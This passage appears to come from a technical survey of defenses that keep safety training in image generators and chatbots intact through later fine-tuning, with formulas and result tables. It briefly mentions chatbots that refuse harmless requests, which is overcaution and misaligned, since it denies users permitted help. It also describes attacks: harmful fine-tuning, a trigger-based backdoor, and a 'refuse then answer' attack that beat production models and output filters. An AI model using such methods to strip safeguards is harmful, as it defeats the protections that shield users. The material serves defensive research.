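$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^+}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(x^--x^+)$$

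The last term is the correction the model has to learn. When the picture is almost pure noise, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the correction is a tenth of the difference between the two images. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ it equals the full difference, and at 0.95 it is 4.4 times the difference. Because the loss squares the model's errors, almost finished pictures would dominate training unless the developer gave them less weight.

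Late recovery would also tend to produce poor pictures. Many safe images could replace an unsafe one, and a squared-error loss trains the model to predict their blurred average. If the blur appears early in the run, later steps can sharpen it, but near the end few steps remain. For an almost finished image, a blank image may be a more achievable target than a convincing substitute, even though Liu and colleagues found that black images were a poor target for ordinary safety training.

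The model's prediction without a prompt would need the same training. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so if training moved only the prompted one to the target, the sampler would overshoot the target by a wide margin. Guidance would have no effect if both predictions matched the target.

Training would also have to include harmless unfinished pictures with their normal targets, especially pictures that resemble unsafe ones, such as those of swimmers or spilled red paint. Without them, the model could learn to alter any figure with bare skin, much as some chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

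Matched pairs are easiest to make for nudity, where clothing is an obvious substitute. They are harder to define for hateful or misleading pictures, because the harm may depend on a caption or on who appears in the image.

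## Protecting safety training from later fine-tuning

Recovery training offers little protection against later fine-tuning on harmful data. Qi and colleagues found that such fine-tuning still made their recovery-trained Llama-2 unsafe, although the model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on benign data. Models therefore need separate defenses against fine-tuning, and which ones can work depends on who runs the training.

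A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the loss and decides which weights may change, so it can build safety into the training procedure. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore any such procedure, so a defense against that person must already be in the weights. Many people who fine-tune downloaded models mean no harm. Alam and colleagues call such a user an "unintentional attacker". These users might adopt a safer procedure if they were given one.

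### Anchoring the first tokens

Harmful fine-tuning changes a chatbot's first few output tokens most, so Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that resists change there:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\rho_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is how many times likelier the token in the new data has become since fine-tuning began, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

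$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start, $\rho_t=1$ and the weight is 1, so training begins as usual. The weight shrinks as a token becomes more likely, and it shrinks very quickly when $\beta_t$ is large. The table shows the weights for the settings Qi and colleagues used.

| Position | $\beta_t$ | Token 10 times likelier | Token 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
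| 2–5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 and later | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

From the second to the fifth token, training nearly stops once a token has become ten times likelier. Later tokens can change almost freely.

Qi and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor attack fine-tunes the model to answer harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The last column gives the score on the fine-tuning task.

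| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pairs | 88.9% | 4.6% | – |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | – |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| School math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 |

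Unlike the gradual start, the constraint also stopped the attack with harmful pairs. Training with it improved performance almost as much as ordinary training did on two of the tasks, but about a quarter less on math. Gemma's chat version showed no such loss. The constraint adds little computation because the safety-trained model's probabilities for the new data never change, so one pass through the data is enough to record them.

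Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed in *No, of Course I Can!* that protecting only the first few tokens of a response is not enough. They point out that earlier fine-tuning attacks changed mainly those tokens, so a provider could block those attacks by having the original safety-trained model write the opening. Their attack trains the model to refuse first and then give the harmful answer. It succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku, both production models, and also got harmful answers past output filters. OpenAI paid a bug bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

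The same attack would probably defeat Qi and colleagues' loss at the settings in the table. The attack's training answers open with a refusal, which is already likely under the safety-trained model, so the constraint has little effect there. The harmful part comes later, where the constraint is weakest. A larger $\beta_t$ at every position would close this gap, but it would also limit what an honest customer could teach the model.

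### What an image generator could anchor

Qi and colleagues' loss needs no harmful examples because it works on the customer's own data. Every answer has an opening, whether it summarizes a chat or refuses a request, so limiting how openings change also protects refusals. Pokémon pictures have no comparable part in common with nude images, so holding an image generator's predictions steady on them would do little to control what it draws when someone asks for nudity.

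An image anchor would therefore need unsafe prompts of its own. If $c_u$ is such a prompt, the provider could fine-tune on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_u,t)-\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(x_t,c_u,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the new pictures and the second holds the response to unsafe prompts close to that of the erased model. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, use a penalty of this form for the opposite purpose. During erasure, it keeps the model's predictions for ordinary prompts close to the original's. Using it during later fine-tuning to protect the erasure seems to be untried, so anchoring has a tested method for text and only a ready ingredient for images.

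Anchoring only the early denoising steps would most closely copy the text method, but it would probably work poorly. When Bandara and colleagues suppressed nudity in only the first few steps, more than half of the previously successful attacks still worked. Anchoring would also preserve any faults in what it anchors, so even a perfectly anchored UCE model would still complete half-drawn churches.

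### Keeping the safety add-on out of training

Modular LoRA, Kim and colleagues' defense, avoids the problem by fine-tuning a model that has no erasure to undo. The developer trains the erasure as a LoRA, detaches it, trains a second LoRA on the new pictures, and then attaches both:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

The table gives the average share of images with exposed body parts after fine-tuning on the three cartoon datasets. The star marks an add-on trained on the original weights $W_0$ alone. The erasure was absent during that training, so nothing pushed the new add-on to learn to reverse it.

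| Erasure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

On a broader set of harmful prompts, ESD's share of inappropriate images rose from 41.4% to 66.6% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and to 48.7% with Modular LoRA. Modular LoRA's protection was weakest when the training data was Danbooru's suggestive illustrations, which raised ESD's nudity rate from 4.5% to 8.5%. Some of that increase may be unrelated to the erasure, because an add-on trained on suggestive pictures can make a model produce more of them. Modular LoRA learned a new subject from a few photographs about as well as full fine-tuning did.

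The method takes almost no computation, but whoever does the fine-tuning must have the original, unsafe model. This suits a company whose customers never see the weights. If a developer publishes the safety add-on as a separate file, a careful user can detach it for fine-tuning and then put it back, but anyone else can leave it off. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

For language models, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, also repair safety by arithmetic on weights, but they combine the models from before and after fine-tuning. In the simplest kind of merge, a weighted average that gives the fine-tuned model a share $\lambda$, the result is

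$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

If fine-tuning canceled a fraction $a$ of the safety training, merging reduces that fraction to $\lambda a$ and shrinks the newly learned skill by the same factor. In practice the tradeoff can be better, because behavior doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Merging is also easier to apply than Modular LoRA because it needs no separate safety add-on. Developers usually train a chatbot's refusals together with its ability to follow instructions, so detaching one would tend to remove the other. Both methods separate one part of the training from the rest, but merging isolates the later fine-tuning, while Modular LoRA isolates the safety training. Adapting Modular LoRA to chatbots would therefore first require safety training that can be removed without damaging other abilities.

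### Projecting updates away from chosen directions

Aladawi and colleagues' defense, projected gradient unlearning, hardens an image generator after erasure and before release. They first choose concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and record the input $r$ that each layer receives while the model denoises images of them. From these inputs they calculate the main directions in each layer, keeping enough to account for a share $\gamma$ of the total. If the columns of $M$ are those directions, then $P=MM^{\top}$ projects onto them. The method then runs 100 more training steps, which for ESD continue the erasure, and changes each layer's gradient $G$ to

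$$G'=G-GP$$

For any input in the chosen directions, $Pr=r$ and so $G'r=0$. The layer's output for that input does not change, and the hardening mostly does not affect pearls and eggs.

The projection applies only to the defender's 100 training steps. A later user trains with ordinary gradients, which can point in any direction. The algebra therefore does not support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that later fine-tuning is guaranteed not to undo the erasure.

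Hardening helped in some tests. Van Gogh's style had returned in the ESD-U model at stage 6 of the fine-tuning sequence, but after hardening the classifier never recognized it in the 30% of images that counts as a revival. The peak was only just below that, at 28.6%, down from 71.4%. Hardening also delayed the golf ball's return in ESD-U, but no setting delayed it in ESD-X. When UCE had failed to erase the golf ball to begin with, hardening made no difference.

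A comparison with 100 extra steps of plain erasure would show how much of the benefit comes from the projection. The results for different values of $\gamma$ are partial evidence that the projection matters. With visually similar concepts, the golf ball returned at stage 2 when $\gamma$ was 0.3 and at stage 4 when it was 0.9. For Van Gogh, 0.5 and 0.7 worked better than either extreme.

In language models, *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* applies a projection during the user's own training, which is where Aladawi and colleagues' guarantee would need it. The standard form of gradient surgery acts when the new data's gradient $g_f$ conflicts with the safety gradient $g_s$, and removes the conflicting part:

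$$g_f'=g_f-\frac{g_f^{\top}g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

If the safety gradient is $(2,-1)$ and the new-data gradient is $(1,3)$, their inner product is $-1$. The corrected gradient is $(1.4,2.8)$, whose inner product with the safety gradient is zero, so to first order the step no longer damages safety. The second-order damage that Springer and colleagues describe can still build up over many steps.

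Both fields use projection. For language models, the provider applies it while running the fine-tuning. For image generators, developers apply it before release, and it is meant to withstand fine-tuning by anyone who has the model, but it has had less success. Gradient surgery isn't specific to text, so a company that fine-tunes image generators could try it with an erasure loss in place of the safety loss.

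### Rehearsing the attack

Other defenses simulate later fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, take an erased model, fine-tune a temporary copy on unsafe pictures, and then adjust the original so that the copy learns less. They also try to make relearning damage related harmless concepts, such as skin in the case of nudity, so that an attacker ends up with a worse model. If the attack is one step of size $\tau$, the quantity they minimize is approximately

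$$-L_u(\theta)+\tau\,\lVert\nabla L_u(\theta)\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_u(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_r(\theta)$$

Here $L_u$ is the noise-prediction loss on unsafe pictures, $L_r$ is the same loss on related harmless ones, and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the second goal. Minimizing the first term makes the model worse at unsafe pictures. The second term reduces the gradient that an attacker would follow to undo this. The third makes the gradients of the two losses oppose each other, so that training the model to produce nudity also makes it worse at drawing skin.

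The table gives the percentage of images with nudity, first for the erased model alone and then with Meta-Unlearning added. The harmful images all came from a single prompt.

| Erasure | Before fine-tuning | Harmful, 50 steps | Harmful, 300 steps | Benign, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 / 0.0 | 23.2 / 4.2 | 53.5 / 38.0 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 43.0 / 15.5 | 53.5 / 35.2 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
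| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 28.2 / 18.3 | 57.8 / 43.0 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 11.3 / 5.6 | 22.5 / 15.5 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

Meta-Unlearning slows relearning but doesn't stop it. For ESD-u, it prevented most of the increase at 50 steps but only about a fifth of it at 300. A flattened slope would produce this result because it is flat only near the starting point. The damage to related concepts also faded. After one step of harmful fine-tuning, a UCE-based model could not generate a recognizable woman, but within a dozen steps it could again, though not well.

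The table also qualifies UCE's good record. Its erasures usually outlast benign fine-tuning, but harmful pictures undid most of this one.

Aladawi and colleagues compared Meta-Unlearning with their own projection method on the ESD-U model. Meta-Unlearning kept the golf ball from returning, with a peak of 22.5%, but Van Gogh's style came back at stage 7. They suggest that a style can return by more routes than an object, too many to simulate. The difference between the methods may be smaller than this result implies, because Van Gogh's style peaked at 35.2% with Meta-Unlearning and 28.6% with projection, and the cutoff for counting it as returned was 30%. Meta-Unlearning took about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory, while projection took six minutes and 12 GB.

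### Varying the rehearsal

Li and colleagues' method, ResAlign, rehearses mainly for the unintentional attacker. It minimizes

$$L_h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_h(\theta)\right]$$

where $L_h$ is low when the model predicts noise badly on unsafe pictures, $R$ keeps ordinary pictures close to the original model's, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is what the weights become after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The bracket measures how much safety that round costs.

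To reduce this cost, training has to know how a change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, and tracing that through every simulated step would take too much memory. Li and colleagues assume instead that fine-tuning ends at a balance between fitting the new data and staying close to the start. The gradient $x$ they need then satisfies

$$(H+I)\,x=g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L_h$ at the fine-tuned weights and $H$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss there. They solve this by repeating $x\leftarrow g-Hx$ five times. With a single weight, $g=1$ and $H=0.25$, the exact answer is 0.8, and starting from zero the five rounds give 1, 0.75, 0.813, 0.797 and 0.801.

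The table shows the share of images generated from I2P prompts that were sexual, before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on two benign datasets. The share was 36.0% for the unedited model.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

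ResAlign's advantage was smaller with a second set of prompts and a different classifier. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, 5.5% of its images were unsafe, compared with 8.2% of ESD's. The method took about one hour on a single graphics card and used at most 56 GB of memory. It also worked on SDXL, where the share of unsafe images rose from 3.3% to at most 5.9%.

Most of ResAlign's benefit came from varying the simulated fine-tuning. Without any simulation, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. A simulation with fixed data and settings lowered it only to 18.3%. Varying the data from round to round lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the learning rate, optimizer and number of steps lowered it to 1.9%.

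The version without simulation, which produced the 22.7%, is close to gradient ascent. When Lu and colleagues used half-finished images to recover erased concepts, gradient ascent left almost nothing to recover. Here, the unsafe content came back after benign fine-tuning. The two experiments erased different concepts and also differed in the penalty that protects ordinary pictures, which may have made the erasure milder here. Still, resisting half-finished images and resisting fine-tuning seem to be separate properties, as UCE's opposite pattern also suggests.

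### Scrambling what the model could relearn

Two other image defenses have the same goal as Meta-Unlearning but do not simulate an attack. In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Pan, Gao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to make its internal representations of harmful and clean images very different. Generating harmful images should then be an unfamiliar task that the model is slow to relearn. After 20 steps of harmful fine-tuning, 20% to 26% of the images that their versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced for sexual prompts were inappropriate, compared with 46% for the unedited model.

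Twenty steps is a short attack, and these models weren't very robust in the ResAlign tests. Benign fine-tuning raised the rate from 7.9% to as much as 24.7% for one version and from 18.3% to 28.3% for the other. Pan and colleagues also trained a much stronger version that stayed below 4% for 200 harmful steps, but its FID was 30.15, about twice the original model's 14.44.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) adapts representation noising, a method from work on language models. Even when a model draws a concept badly, its middle layers can still hold detailed information about it, which fine-tuning could use to restore the output. GIFT therefore pushes the model's activations for unsafe pictures toward random noise with the same mean and variance. These updates change only the cross-attention layers and alternate with ordinary training on safe pictures.

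When Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned an ESD model on 20 Van Gogh images, it recovered the style within 100 steps. The GIFT model produced noise until about step 600, then began to copy the training images. It still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. IMMA, an earlier defense that does simulate attacks, produced noise throughout but damaged the model's ability to draw and learn safe subjects. GIFT handles one concept at a time and needs example pictures of that concept. For explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues illustrate GIFT's resistance with sample images, which makes GIFT hard to compare with ResAlign.

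Of these defenses, representation noising is the clearest example of a single method tried on both language models and image generators. The idea of rehearsal has also been applied to both, but with separate procedures for text and images.

### Tamper-resistant language models

The best-known rehearsal method for language models is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which hardens a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues later found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that modest changes to the fine-tuning setup could defeat both TAR and representation noising. GIFT's results on images should be tested in the same way, with many learning rates, optimizers and random seeds.

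*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports a rehearsal method that outperforms TAR while lowering the score on a test of general knowledge by at most one percentage point. The paper suggests that rehearsal might help because ordinary unlearning may leave a harmful circuit inactive, and training can't remove a circuit that has no effect on the output. A simulated attack reactivates the circuit so that the next unlearning step can act on it. In the paper's hundreds of small experiments, almost every method made the model bad at the unwanted material, but relearning usually restored the ability at once. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) aims to make unlearning in language models withstand training that the developer did not foresee, as ResAlign's varied simulations do for image generators.

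An attacker's choice of optimizer can undo a defense. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) bases its defense on how slowly plain gradient descent would relearn an erased concept. When the attacker used Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, Stable Diffusion relearned the concept about as easily as it did after other erasure methods. ResAlign's simulations include both optimizers, but its rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was still higher with Adam (6.9%) than with plain gradient descent (1.2%).

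Fine-tuning on harmful data remains the hardest case for any defense stored in the weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, most erased models produced unsafe images almost as often as the unedited model once a fifth of the fine-tuning pictures were unsafe. ResAlign's rate also rose, but it stayed well below the others. Li and colleagues doubt that complete resistance is possible, because an attacker can teach unsafe content as a new subject, which a pretrained generator can learn from a handful of pictures. Filtering the pretraining data does not remove that ability.
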